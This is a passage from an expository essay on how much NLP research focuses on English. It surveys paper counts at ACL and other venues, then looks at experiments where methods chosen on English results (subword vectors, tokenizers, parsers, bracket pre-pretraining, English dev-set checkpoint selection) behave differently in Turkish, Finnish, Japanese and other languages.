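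Each survey had its own method, so Bender warns against reading the table from top to bottom as a trend, with English's share falling until 2009, recovering, falling again in 2015 and then rising by 15 points in a year. Only the four counts by Mielke form a series, and in them English's share at ACL barely changes over twelve years: 87%, 87%, 86% and 90%.

The 2015 figure comes from Robert Munro's *Languages at ACL This Year* (2015). Four crowdsourced workers read each of about 300 abstracts and listed the languages it named, and someone with a doctorate in NLP settled about ten cases where they disagreed. Munro split the credit when an abstract named several languages, so a Chinese–English translation paper gave Chinese half a point. This helps explain why Chinese got 5% here and 13% in Mielke's count a year later. The conference took place in Beijing, and by Munro's figures Chinese had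 about 15% of the world's speakers.

Munro also reports that 81% of the papers did not state what language they studied, and that he and his helpers had to infer from the content that it was only English. This is hard to reconcile with a total of 75% for English. The two percentages may have different bases, but Munro doesn't explain the difference, so the 2015 count is best treated as rough.

### English-only papers in 2021

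Ruder, Vulić and Søgaard (2022), in *Square One Bias in NLP*, classified by hand all 461 papers presented as talks at ACL 2021, out of 779 at the main conference. They found that 69.4% evaluated only on English. The share varied widely by research area. It was 100% in sentiment analysis, 91.7% in summarisation, 90.5% among the 42 papers on dialogue systems and 66.7% among the 42 on machine learning methods.

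None of the 58 papers in the area for machine translation and multilingual work evaluated only on English, compared with about 79% of the remaining papers. Much of the conferences' work on other languages is thus in one area, while a typical paper on dialogue or summarisation involves only English.

Of the 35 papers in the datasets and evaluation area in 2021, 77.1% studied only English. This also affects later research, because researchers use the datasets built in one year to choose between methods in the next.

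Ruder and colleagues use their counts to define the typical NLP experiment, which they call "square one". The researcher evaluates only on English and tries to raise accuracy or a similar score, without considering fairness, efficiency or interpretability (how far people can understand a system's workings). They argue that this prototype influences how people think about research. Researchers depart from it to contribute something new, but usually in only one direction at a time, so a paper on many languages reports only accuracy and a paper on fairness studies only English.

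The evidence for that pattern is weaker than it first appears. Of the 461 papers, 13.9% contributed something on multilinguality, 17.8% on efficiency, 11.7% on interpretability and 6.3% on fairness. If these topics were independent, about 7.6% of papers would combine two or more. The actual figure was 6.1%, which is not clearly different in a sample of this size. Some combinations do seem unusually rare, though. By chance, about 14 papers would have combined at least two of multilinguality, fairness and interpretability, but Ruder and colleagues found fewer than five. Multilingual papers often covered efficiency too, but seldom fairness or interpretability.

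Ruder and colleagues also looked at the eight papers that won the ACL's Test-of-Time awards in 2021 and 2022. Seven used only English, which they take as a sign that the prototype affects what the field values. But the winning papers date from 1995–96 and 2010–11, and English appeared in 86% to 90% of ACL papers in Mielke's counts from 2004 onwards. Seven out of eight is about what a random draw from such a conference would give, so the awards don't show a preference for English beyond its ordinary share.

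### The latest large count

The largest recent count comes from a study of peer review. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* reports that reviewers treat papers on languages other than English worse. To test this, Barkhordar and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to sort 7,906 papers from 2023 to 2025 by the languages they studied, based on their titles, abstracts and reviews. Most of the papers came from ACL and from EMNLP, another leading conference.

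| Language of study | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 6,152 | 77.8% |
| One other language | 350 | 4.4% |
| Several named languages | 903 | 11.4% |
| Several languages, not fully named | 333 | 4.2% |
| No natural language | 168 | 2.1% |

About 18 papers studied English alone for every one that studied a single other language. Of the 350 papers on a single other language, 178 studied Chinese, 27 Arabic and 18 German. Turkish does not appear in the breakdown, which leaves out languages with fewer than five papers or ten reviews.

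The researchers instructed the model to record English whenever a paper used datasets known to be English, such as GLUE, and mentioned no other language. This rule is sensible, but it can count papers that don't concern any language as English. When the researchers labelled 100 papers by hand to check the model, they found two such papers, both of which the model had recorded as English. In the same check, 96% of the papers that the model placed in the single-language category belonged there. If that rate holds for the English papers in the full corpus, the true English-only share is nearer 75% than 78%.

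The corpus also includes only part of each conference, namely papers whose reviews are public, most of which were accepted. If reviewers are harder on work about other languages, submitted papers would have focused somewhat less on English than the papers in the corpus do. For describing published research, this possible bias matters less than the missing papers, which may differ from the rest in ways nobody has measured.

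The difference between the 69.4% from 2021 and the 78% is not reliable evidence that NLP has become more centred on English. Ruder and colleagues labelled the talks from one conference by hand, while Barkhordar and colleagues labelled papers from several conferences with a model that defaulted to English. These choices could easily account for the difference.

### Papers that never say "English"

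Papers don't always name the language they study, which makes the languages harder to count. In *Do we Name the Languages we Study?*, Ducel, Fort and colleagues (2022) measured how often papers do, comparing ACL with the Language Resources and Evaluation Conference (LREC), a biennial meeting where researchers mainly present datasets and tests. One author read and labelled 970 papers, and the other three checked a sample. They counted a paper as naming its language if the name appeared anywhere in the text.

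At LREC, 90% of the papers named the language they studied, compared with 55% at ACL. Some of the others had no language to name, for instance because they were theoretical, but 32% of ACL papers should have named one and did not, four times the share at LREC. Whenever the researchers could work out the unnamed language, it was English.

Ducel and colleagues then trained a program on the labelled papers and ran it on 13,931 papers going back to 1979 for ACL and 2000 for LREC. The share of ACL papers that named a language stayed mostly between 50% and 60% for four decades. It rose in 2020, the year after Bender's essay made the Bender Rule widely known, but their data ends that year.

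Leaving English unnamed distorts any count that relies on searching for language names. Such a search misses English papers most often, because a team that works on another language, such as Turkish, nearly always names it. In LREC papers, Ducel and colleagues found more mentions of German than of English, which had less than 16% of the total. They expected Chinese to overtake English in mentions within a few years, but pointed out that this would not make it the more studied language.

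Language models can identify the languages a paper studies from context instead of searching for names, but people also find this task hard. For *A Benchmark and Evaluation of Automated Language of Study Extraction*, Gagnier and Kirubakaran (2026) drew 431 papers at random from the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, and each independently listed the languages studied in every paper. Their lists matched exactly for only 73.2% of the papers, and they agreed less about English than about Chinese or Turkish. The best of four language models, GPT-4o mini, matched their final list for 64.6% of the papers in a test set. Gagnier and Kirubakaran attribute many of the errors to a bias towards English.

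Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer and larger model, matched the human labels for 93% of the papers in the peer-review study. Its test may have been easier, though. Of those 100 papers, 86 studied a single language, so a program that always answered "English" would probably have scored well too.

After settling their disagreements, Gagnier and Kirubakaran counted English as a language of study in 204 of the 431 papers, or 47%, followed by Chinese in 58 and Japanese in 43. Twelve papers studied Turkish. The margin of error on the English figure is about five percentage points either way for a random sample of this size, so chance can't explain why it is so far below the figures for ACL. The mix of papers probably explains much of the gap, because the Anthology also includes the proceedings of LREC and hundreds of workshops. English is more dominant at the most prestigious conferences than in the field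 as a whole.

### More languages, or just more papers?

In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) sorted 2,485 languages into six classes by how much data each had, based on labelled datasets in two large catalogues and the number of Wikipedia pages. The top class has seven languages, including English, Spanish and Japanese, with about 2.5 billion speakers between them. Turkish, Russian and Korean are in the class below. The bottom class contains 2,191 languages, 88% of the total, which have almost no data and about a billion speakers between them.

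The number of speakers does not explain these differences. Dutch has about 29 million native speakers and Somali about 18 million. Yet when Joshi and colleagues checked, Dutch had 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 datasets in the catalogues, while Somali had 5,500 articles and two datasets.

They then searched papers from 11 conferences, journals and workshop series, most of them going back to 1990, for the names of languages. They ranked the languages at each venue by the number of papers that mentioned them, and the seven languages in the top class stood at or near the top everywhere. To measure how evenly a conference spread its attention, they used entropy. If *p*ⱼ is the share of all mentions that language *j* receives, the entropy is

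*S* = −Σ *p*ⱼ ln *p*ⱼ

A conference that mentioned only English would have an entropy of 0, and one that mentioned ten languages equally often would have ln 10, or about 2.3. Joshi and colleagues found the most even spread of languages at LREC and the workshops. Entropy rose markedly at ACL and three other conferences in the 2010s, and they suggest that new techniques for working across languages may have caused the rise.

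Entropy can rise without English's share falling. Suppose English gets 80% of the mentions at a conference and ten other languages get 2% each. The entropy is 0.96. If forty languages share the remaining 20% equally instead, the entropy rises to 1.24, though English still has 80%. Something like this may have happened at ACL, where entropy rose in the 2010s while Mielke's figures for English stayed level. Mentions are also only a rough guide to which languages people study. A paper may mention Turkish only as a plan for future work, and a search for Even, a language of Siberia, will also match the English word "even".

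*The Rise of AfricaNLP* (Belay, Hussen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of papers on African languages grew steadily from 2005 and then much faster after 2019. The researchers found 36,494 papers by searching two databases for the names of African countries, languages and research groups. They used two language models to pick out likely candidates, then checked 2,281 titles and abstracts themselves and kept 1,902. They link the faster growth to volunteer research communities and to multilingual models that can be adapted with little data. Even so, 1,902 papers over two decades is less than a third of the number of English-only papers in the 2023–25 peer-review corpus.

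*Beyond Good Intentions* (2026) counts 1,254 papers in the ACL Anthology for 2000 and 2,824 for 2013. Because the yearly total more than doubled, the number of papers on languages other than English could have doubled without their share increasing.

Research on the safety of large language models, such as work on stopping them from giving harmful answers, is a recent example. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers published at ACL's conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024. The numbers of English-only papers and papers covering other languages both grew, but the English-only lead widened from 5 papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024. Chinese, a language with plenty of data, appeared about a tenth as often as English. Of the English-only papers, 50.6% never named the language they studied.

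Yong and colleagues describe this as a growing gap, which is true of the number of papers but not necessarily of the shares. If 80% of the papers had been English-only in both years, a lead of 5 would mean about 8 papers in total and a lead of 83 would mean about 138. The lead would have grown more than sixteenfold while the shares stayed the same. Their figures do show that research on other languages was not catching up in volume.

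The counts make it fairly clear that there is more research on languages other than English than ever before. In the 2023–25 corpus, 1,253 papers named at least one language besides English, more than ten times the total number of long papers at ACL 2008. But there is no good evidence that the English share at the main conferences has fallen. It held steady in Mielke's counts until 2016, and the later figures of 69% and 78% for English-only papers were produced with different methods, so they can't establish a trend.

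For someone who needs a Turkish parser, the number of papers on Turkish matters more, and Joshi and colleagues found signs of a dedicated community of researchers working on that language. The share matters more for Bender's argument, because if three quarters of researchers at the main conferences look only at English results, most choices between methods there will depend on those results, however many papers on Turkish also appear.

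### What a count leaves out

These surveys record the languages on which authors report results, which may not be the languages that guided their decisions. Dasgupta and Ng would be counted as studying four languages, although they based a key setting of their program on two. If a team tuned a system on English and then ran it once on ten other languages, its paper would look linguistically very diverse. Counts also give every paper equal weight, so BERT, one of hundreds of English-only papers from its year, counts no more than one that nobody ever used.

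A count also can't show whether testing on English made the methods any worse. In a survey, an English-only paper on BERT, whose design carried over well to Turkish, would fall in the same category as one on whole-word counting, which did badly in Finnish.

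## Experiments that compare the same method across languages

To show that methods chosen on English suit English better than other languages, researchers need controlled comparisons. They test at least two methods on the same text and task in one language, then repeat the comparison in another language to see whether the same method performs best.

The size of the difference between two methods matters as well as which one scores higher. Suppose a new method takes twice as long to train and beats the old one by one point in English and ten in Turkish. A team that sees only the English results may decide that one point isn't worth the extra training time. Turkish users then miss a ten-point improvement, even though the new method ranked first in both languages. The Morfessor scores followed this pattern, with a tiny gain in English and a large one in Turkish.

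### Word vectors that look inside words

A word vector is a list of a few hundred numbers that represents a word. Skip-gram, a method in the word2vec package, learns these numbers by adjusting each word's vector until it predicts the words nearby in a text. Words that appear in similar contexts, such as *soup* and *stew*, end up with similar vectors. But skip-gram, like whole-word counting, treats Turkish *evimde* ("in my house") and *evimden* ("from my house") as separate words, and it has no vector for a form missing from the training text.

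*Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information* (Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues, 2016) represents each word as the sum of a vector for the word itself and vectors for every run of three to six characters in it. All four three-letter runs in *evimde* also occur in *evimden*, so text containing either form helps to train both.

They trained both kinds of vector on Wikipedia in nine languages, though not in Turkish or Finnish. They tested how well the similarity of two words' vectors matched people's ratings of how similar the words were. They also used the vectors to complete analogies, either grammatical (*walk* is to *walked* as *play* is to what?) or about meaning (*Paris* is to *France* as *Rome* is to what?).

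| Test | Language | Whole words (skip-gram) | With character runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, common words | English | 72 | 71 |
| Similarity, rare words | English | 43 | 47 |
| Similarity | German | 61 | 70 |
| Similarity | Russian | 59 | 66 |
| Grammatical analogies | English | 70.1 | 74.9 |
| Grammatical analogies | German | 44.5 | 56.4 |
| Grammatical analogies | Czech | 52.8 | 77.8 |
| Analogies of meaning | English | 78.5 | 77.8 |
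| Analogies of meaning | German | 66.5 | 62.3 |

Whole-word vectors beat the new vectors on only one of the ten similarity tests, the English one with common words. A team that relied on that test would have had no reason to adopt the new vectors, which also took about 50% longer to train. But the difference was only one point on a few hundred word pairs, and the new vectors did better on two other English tests, so English data could have led a developer to either choice, depending on the test.

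Using character n-grams raised scores on grammatical analogies by 5 points in English, 12 in German and 25 in Czech. Different researchers wrote the questions for each language, which may explain some of the variation, but the order is what one would expect, since German inflects words more than English does, and Czech more than German. BERT and most later models split rare words into pieces, so researchers now debate where to split words rather than whether to.

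### Two ways to cut a word

BPE builds its vocabulary by merging frequent pairs. The main alternative, the unigram tokenizer, starts with a very long list of character strings from the training text, estimates how probable each one is, and repeatedly discards the least useful ones. It then splits each word into the pieces whose probabilities have the highest product.

*Byte Pair Encoding is Suboptimal for Language Model Pretraining* (Bostrom and Durrett, 2020) gives the example of *tricycles*, which BPE split into *t*, *ric*, *y* and *cles*, while the unigram tokenizer split it into *tri*, *cycle* and *s*. BPE applies its merges in the order it learned them and can't undo any. It had probably learned *cles* from common words such as *articles* and *vehicles*, and once those letters were merged, the plural *s* couldn't be a separate token.

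The unigram tokenizer avoids this by comparing the probabilities of whole splits. Suppose, with invented figures, that *tri* is 1 in 5,000 of all pieces in the text, *cycle* 1 in 10,000 and *s* 1 in 50. Their product is 1 in 2.5 billion. If the other split has *t* at 1 in 500, *ric* at 1 in 5,000, *y* at 1 in 200 and *cles* at 1 in 20,000, its product is 1 in 10 trillion, so the first split is 4,000 times as probable.

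Bostrom and Durrett pretrained two models on English Wikipedia and two on Japanese Wikipedia. Within each pair, only the tokenizer differed.

| Task | Language | BPE | Unigram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions (exact matches) | English | 80.6 | 81.8 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | English | 81.4 | 82.8 |
| Finding names | English | 90.2 | 90.4 |
| Answering questions (exact matches) | Japanese | 41.4 | 53.7 |

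The unigram tokenizer performed better in both English and Japanese, so testing in English alone would have led to the right choice. But its gain on question answering was only one point in English, which a developer could easily ignore, and ten times as large in Japanese. Bostrom and Durrett checked the papers behind six well-known models, including BERT and GPT-2, and found that only one mentioned comparing tokenizers.

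The gap between 1.2 and 12.3 points has several possible causes. Japanese is written without spaces, so a tokenizer can put the end of one word and the start of the next in a single token. The Japanese models also had about a fifth as much pretraining text as the English ones, and about 5,000 training questions instead of 88,000. Bostrom and Durrett had the resources for only one pretraining run per tokenizer, so chance may have contributed too.

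"Byte Pair Encoding is Suboptimal for Language Model Pretraining" suggests that the unigram tokenizer does better because it splits words more closely along their real parts. The paper's own figures make this doubtful as an explanation for the Japanese result. Switching from byte-pair encoding to the unigram tokenizer raised the F-score for matching linguists' boundaries from 19.3 to 30.3 in English but only from 73.8 to 77.2 in Japanese, even though the switch helped much more in Japanese.

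Later studies haven't settled whether tokenizers work better when they split words at the boundaries between their meaningful parts. Catherine Arnett and Benjamin Bergen list many of these studies in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* Some researchers got better results with this approach in Latvian, Arabic and Hebrew, others found no benefit in Czech, Kazakh, Spanish or Turkish, and studies of Korean have found both.

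### A parser that prefers English trees

A parser groups the words of a sentence into nested phrases. In *she [ate [the soup]]*, the nesting deepens towards the right, which linguists call right-branching. In *[[my friend's] sister's] dog*, it deepens towards the left. English has both patterns, but right-branching is much more common.

In 2018 Shen and colleagues published a parser that works without hand-parsed examples. A language model gives each word a score, and the parser splits the sentence just before the word with the highest score. It then splits each part the same way until only single words remain. Several other teams adopted the procedure to test how much grammar their language models had learned.

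Dyer, Melis and Blunsom (2019), in *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing*, showed that the procedure favours right-branching trees whatever the language model has learned. If *grow* has the highest score in their example, *some trees grow branches leftwards*, the parser first separates *some trees* from *grow branches leftwards*. *Grow* still has the highest score in the second part, so the parser must split it off next, leaving *branches leftwards* as a phrase. It can never group *grow branches* and then add *leftwards*, although that is the correct analysis.

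The parser can produce 13 of the 14 possible trees for a five-word sentence. This share falls as sentences get longer, and the same counting method gives 2,327 of 4,862 for ten words. The trees it can produce also tend to branch to the right. If the scores are random, a phrase of a given length is twice as likely to appear at the end of a sentence as at the beginning.

To measure the benefit in English, Dyer and colleagues ran the parser with random scores on newspaper sentences of up to ten words. Its F-score was 37.5, against 33.7 for trees drawn uniformly at random and 31.6 for a mirror-image parser biased toward left-branching trees. With scores from an LSTM language model, the original parser reached 60.1 and the mirror-image parser 46.3. Both parsers used the same scores from the same network, so the difference of nearly 14 points came from the direction of the bias.

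Dyer and colleagues ran these tests only on English, so they established the preference without measuring how much it would hurt performance in a left-branching language. *On the Branching Bias of Syntax Extracted from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) extended the work to Chinese, which it classifies as right-branching like English, and to German, which it describes as leaning toward left-branching. It also identified two procedures with almost no preference for either direction. BERT did about equally well on both kinds of branching when used with one of these, which showed that the preference for English trees came from the procedure, a part that can be replaced.

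Ruder and colleagues suspect that some newer models have a similar weakness. These models save computation by letting each word draw information only from a window of nearby text, which might cause trouble in languages where related words can be far apart. Ruder and colleagues cite no test of this.

### An average that hides a reversal

Pikuliak and Šimko found a clear reversal in results that Rahimi and colleagues published in 2019. The task was to find names of people, places and organisations in text, in 41 languages. One method learned from labelled text in several other languages, while the other learned from a small amount of labelled text in the language itself. The first method had the better average, 64.5 against 62.1.

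Pikuliak and Šimko then plotted the results on a map that places languages with similar structures close together. The method with the better average won mainly in one cluster of European languages. The other method won in all the non-European languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Tamil, and in Greek, Russian, Bulgarian, Macedonian and Ukrainian, which don't use the Latin alphabet. Germanic, Romance and Slavic languages made up 55% of the sample, enough to decide which method had the better average.

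They chose this comparison because the pattern was unusually obvious, and they don't expect to find it in most papers. Still, the comparison shows that adding languages to a test isn't always enough, since a developer who picked the method with the best average over 41 languages would have chosen the wrong one for Tamil.

### Practising on brackets before learning a language

Pre-pretraining is a more recent technique that researchers first demonstrated on English. Before training a language model on human language, developers briefly train it on an artificial language made of brackets. The brackets can be nested, so that each pair closes before the pair around it, as in ( [ { } ] ), or shuffled, so that pairs can cross, as in ( [ ) ]. Human sentences also contain related words separated by other words, such as *dogs* and *bark* in *the dogs that chased the cat bark*, so training on brackets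 first might help the model learn human language.

In 2025 Hu and colleagues reported that a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) needed 33% fewer tokens of English after such practice. The ACL named their work an outstanding paper. The 33% figure came from a single training run, and the researchers didn't test any other language.

Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, repeated the experiment with English, Albanian, Czech, Danish, Dutch and Finnish. They trained each model on brackets for 500 steps and then on about 655 million tokens of text. They tested three model sizes, two tokenizers (from Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3) and four bracket languages (nested or shuffled, with 64 or 128 kinds of bracket). They ran every combination with three different random seeds, which set a model's starting values and should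 make no difference to a sound method.

They measured success within each language. A model without bracket practice reads all its text and reaches a certain error. If the model with practice reaches the same error after 500 million tokens, including the brackets, instead of 655 million, the gain is 24%. If it never reaches that error, the result is a loss, which they calculated by swapping the two models' roles.

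With the smallest model, each language had eight set-ups, one for each pairing of a tokenizer with a bracket language:

| Language | Gain in all three runs | Mixed | Loss in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Danish | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Czech | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Dutch | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Finnish | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Albanian | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The gain appeared again in English, but in the other five languages only 13 of 40 set-ups improved in every run. The English result also weakened as the models grew. With the middle-sized model, 4 of the 8 set-ups improved in every run, but only 2 did with the largest.

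The eight set-ups are also less independent than they look, because models trained on different bracket languages seem to share a comparison model. With the largest model and the Gemma tokenizer, all four bracket languages produced gains in English of 16% to 18% on the first seed and losses of 17% to 22% on the second. An unusually good or bad comparison model would explain why all four gained on one seed and lost on the other.

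Nested brackets of 128 kinds worked most reliably. With the smallest model and the Llama tokenizer, they helped in all six languages in every run. English gained between 18% and 24%, and two of the three Finnish runs gained 22% and 23%. The other five combinations of size and tokenizer gave these results for the same bracket language, with one percentage for each run:

| Model and tokenizer | English | Danish | Finnish |
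|---|---|---|---|
| Small, Gemma | +20, +7, +4 | −9, +7, +12 | −30, −32, −12 |
| Medium, Llama | +8, +6, +13 | +21, +20, +22 | +17, +26, +27 |
| Medium, Gemma | +4, +9, +17 | −12, −9, −12 | −10, −2, −5 |
| Large, Llama | +12, +2, +2 | −16, −4, −3 | −23, −2, −22 |
| Large, Gemma | +18, −19, +21 | −9, +13, +3 | +16, −18, −15 |

In three of the five rows, every English run gained and every Finnish run lost. A team that tested only on English would have adopted a technique that made the Finnish models worse. We would expect this kind of reversal if testing on English shapes which methods become popular. But in one row, Danish and Finnish gained more than English.

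The structure of the languages doesn't explain these results well. Danish is closely related to English and has few forms per word, yet it lost every time in two of the three rows where Finnish did. Riazhskykh and colleagues found almost no relation between the gains and more than 20 properties of the languages. They had expected shuffled brackets to be most useful in languages where grammatical links often cross, but found no consistent sign of this.

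The settings may matter more. Riazhskykh and colleagues represented each bracket as a number, following Hu and colleagues' work on English. The Gemma tokenizer splits these numbers into digits while the Llama tokenizer doesn't, which could be one reason for the difference between the two. In one unstable Czech set-up, 1,000 steps of practice worked better than the usual 500. Adjusting the technique for Finnish might improve results in that language, though nobody has shown this yet.

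The experiment covers only six European languages, all written in the Latin alphabet, and models far smaller than commercial ones. Its results show that a gain from one English run is weak evidence that a method helps in other languages, and not very strong evidence that it helps in English.

### Does rich morphology make a language harder to predict?

Other researchers have compared languages instead of comparing methods within a language. They ask whether language models do worse on morphologically rich languages and, if so, whether the cause is the languages' structure, a shortage of text, or how people measure text and errors.

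Cotterell and colleagues measured how hard a language is to model by the number of bits a model needs to encode a sentence, divided by the number of characters in the English translation so that languages with longer spellings didn't look easier. Their LSTM needed 0.85 bits per character for English and 1.05 for Finnish. Across 21 languages, difficulty had a correlation of 0.59 with the number of grammatical categories a language marks on its words. When the researchers replaced every word with its dictionary form, the correlation disappeared, and Finnish became slightly easier than English.

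The endings therefore caused the difficulty. They may be hard to predict because they carry extra information, or because the models miss clues that would make them predictable. Cotterell and colleagues did not determine which explanation is correct.

Their comparison of methods supports testing on English. The LSTM beat the n-gram model in all 21 languages, so the English ranking held in each of them. The improvement was smallest in Finnish, at 0.13 bits, compared with 0.25 in English. But it was 0.23 in Czech, which marks almost as many categories as Finnish.

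A year later, in *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?*, Mielke, Cotterell and others tried to reproduce the effect with better language models and a new way of estimating difficulty. The correlation fell to about 0.1, too small to distinguish from zero. Finnish had become much easier, which they attribute to better tuning, so some of its earlier difficulty had apparently come from a fault in the models. Lithuanian, which has many word endings, was among the easiest languages.

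They didn't rule out an effect of morphology. The number of different words in a text still predicted difficulty for models that used BPE, and texts in languages with many word endings tend to contain more different words. They conceded that the earlier claim "may very well hold true after all".

They also tested the number of BPE merges, a setting that developers often choose on English. The best number of merges, as a fraction of the number of distinct words in the text, was 0.8 for English, 0.3 for Finnish and 0.2 for Estonian. But using each language's best setting instead of 0.4 for all of them barely changed the estimates of difficulty. If the exact setting hardly matters, choosing it on English does little harm to other languages, even if the best setting for English is unusual.

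The results for 50 languages mentioned earlier came from a study by Gerz and colleagues. In *Morphology Matters*, Park and colleagues later re-examined the disagreement using Bible translations in 92 languages. They filled gaps in the typological database by hand and trained LSTMs on the same verses in every language. With BPE, several measures of morphology were associated with greater difficulty for the models. Park and colleagues then changed how they split words.

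One verse reads in English "And he killed James the brother of John with the sword". In the Turkish version, BPE left *kılıçla* ("with the sword") whole and split *Yuhannanın* ("John's") in the middle of the name, into *Yuhan* and *nanın*. Morfessor split both words correctly, into *kılıç* and *la* and into *Yuhanna* and *nın*. Hand-built analysers also split *öldürdü* ("killed") into *öl* (die), *dür* (cause) and *dü* (past tense).

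Morfessor reduced the effect of morphology in more languages than BPE did, and the hand-built analysers worked best where they were available. So the penalty for rich morphology depends partly on the tokenizer. But when Vania and Lopez (2017) built word representations from these kinds of units in ten languages, BPE always beat Morfessor. The better choice may depend on the rest of the system as well as on the language.

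Arnett and Bergen compared agglutinative languages, such as Turkish, with fusional ones, such as Spanish. Agglutinative languages tend to add a separate ending for each piece of information, while fusional languages tend to pack several pieces into one ending. Models did worse on the agglutinative group even when trained on equal numbers of tokens, but Arnett and Bergen offered an explanation other than word structure.

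Their proposed explanation was the way computers store text. In the standard encoding, UTF-8, a basic Latin letter takes one byte, the Turkish letters *ç* and *ı* take two each, and a Khmer character takes three. *I left my house* takes 15 bytes, while its Turkish translation, *Evimden çıktım*, takes 17 despite being one character shorter. In extreme cases, a text needs five times as many bytes as its English equivalent, so files of the same size can contain very different amounts of information.

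To test this, Arnett and Bergen used a collection of models called Goldfish, whose developers had given each language extra bytes to make up for the difference. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses between at each token (lower is better), averaged 143.6 for agglutinative languages and 132.6 for fusional ones, a difference that was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.077). They concluded that word structure doesn't make a language harder for a model to learn, and that differences in the amount of data explain the gap.

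Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, argue that this conclusion goes too far. Arnett and Bergen changed the languages, tokenizers and models between tests, as well as the amount of text, so any of these could have narrowed the gap. Only three languages appeared in all three of their main tests. A p-value of 0.077 means that a gap at least this large would turn up about once in 13 attempts if there were no real difference, which is weak evidence of a difference but not evidence that there is none.

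Poelman and colleagues also object to comparing perplexity across languages at all. The Spanish sentence *Sabe jugar al ajedrez* can be translated as *Do you know how to play chess* or *Can you play chess*. If the Spanish sentence has a perplexity of 20 and the English ones have perplexities of 22 and 18, which language looks easier depends on the translation chosen.

Arnett and Bergen also checked whether tokenizers cut agglutinative words in worse places. They found the opposite, with an average score of 66% for agglutinative languages and 53% for fusional ones. But the score covers only the boundary between the stem and the first ending. The Turkish word *arabaları* ("the cars", as an object) consists of *araba*, *lar* and *ı*. A tokenizer that splits it into *araba* and *ları* gets full marks, despite merging two endings. One that splits it into *arabalar* and *ı* gets zero, although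 its only cut is correct. When Poelman and colleagues counted every boundary, the F-scores were 56 for Hungarian, 47 for Turkish, 40 for English and 25 for Finnish, with neither group consistently ahead.

They propose another possible cause, the number of different tokens that can stand next to a given token inside a word. In the same European Parliament debates, the average was 2.1 in English, 4.0 in German and 7.1 in Finnish. A model that predicts one token at a time has more possible tokens to choose from in Finnish. They haven't yet tested whether this number predicts how well models perform.

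The fairest test they describe would train two models in each language with the same design and tokenizer, one on a fixed number of bytes and the other on the adjusted number. Until someone runs this test, we won't know how much of the gap comes from word structure. The gap shrank when researchers tuned their models better and measured text more fairly, which is a reason to be cautious about blaming the languages.

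### Which results a shortage of data can't explain

Problems with encoding and with comparing perplexity across languages matter much less when researchers compare two methods within one language, because they train both methods on the same text and give them the same test. The amount of text can still matter, since a method may be most useful when text is scarce.

The result for word vectors holds despite this objection. Bojanowski and colleagues also used their vectors as a starting point for language models in several languages, with about a million tokens of training text in each. Compared with whole-word vectors, vectors built from character runs reduced perplexity by 13% in Russian, 8% in Czech, 3% in Spanish and 2% in French. The languages with more word endings still gained the most when the amount of text was equal.

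The right-branching parser also remains a valid example. It favors right-branching trees even when its scores are random, so no amount of text in another language would remove the preference. The harm this causes has not been measured.

The evidence from the other cases is weaker. Japanese may have gained so much from the unigram tokenizer because its models had less text and far fewer practice questions. In the name-finding task, the European languages may have done better because the method could use labelled text from closely related languages, while Tamil had no such text. Tamil would still be at a disadvantage, but because of the available data rather than the structure of the language.

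Each pre-pretraining comparison used the same amount of text in the same language, so a shortage of Finnish text isn't an obvious explanation for the Finnish losses. Chance is a more plausible explanation, because there were only three runs and a change of seed can turn an 18% gain into a 19% loss.

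## Experiments on using English to choose between methods

Researchers often have only English scores when they choose between versions of a system. Several groups have tested how well such choices work in other languages. Their results are evidence about the correlation *r* in the model of selection above, which determines how much of the benefit of choosing by English scores reaches speakers of another language, such as Turkish.

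### Choosing a snapshot of a model

During fine-tuning, teams save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at regular intervals, and the last isn't always the best. In cross-lingual transfer, they usually keep the checkpoint that scores highest on an English development set. They avoid labelled data in the target language because the purpose of transfer is to do without it.

In *Don't Use English Dev* (2020), Keung, Lu and colleagues point out that four papers ran the same experiment and got very different results. Each fine-tuned Multilingual BERT on English news stories from the MLDoc dataset, then used it to sort stories in other languages by topic. Accuracy ranged from 93.2% to 94.2% in English, but from 56.5% to 73.2% in Japanese.

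Keung and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning ten times, changing only the random seed. The checkpoints with the best English scores had accuracies between 96.8% and 97.7% on the English development set, but between 63.4% and 78.4% on French stories.

The researchers used directional agreement to measure how well English scores track scores in another language. They drew random pairs of checkpoints whose test accuracy in the target language differed by at least half a percentage point, and counted how often the checkpoint with the higher English development score also had the higher test accuracy in the target language. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. For comparison, they did the same with a development set in the target language.

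They also used XNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in 15 languages. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. These are some of the results:

| Task | Target language | Agreement with English development set | Agreement with target-language development set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLDoc | Spanish | 59% | 92% |
| MLDoc | French | 57% | 97% |
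| MLDoc | Chinese | 50% | 95% |
| MLDoc | Japanese | 42% | 98% |
| XNLI | French | 88% | 87% |
| XNLI | Spanish | 76% | 78% |
| XNLI | Chinese | 70% | 93% |
| XNLI | Vietnamese | 42% | 93% |
| XNLI | Turkish | 35% | 85% |

On MLDoc, English scores were little better than chance. On XNLI, they were about as useful for French and Spanish as scores in those languages. Keung and colleagues attribute the higher agreement on XNLI to its test sets, which are professional translations of the same English sentences.

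For Turkish, the checkpoint that did better in English did worse about two-thirds of the time. Keung and colleagues suspect catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it learns something new. Multilingual BERT learns some Turkish during pretraining, but fine-tuning on English alone may erode it while English accuracy keeps rising. Turkish accuracy fell somewhat as fine-tuning went on, which fits this explanation.

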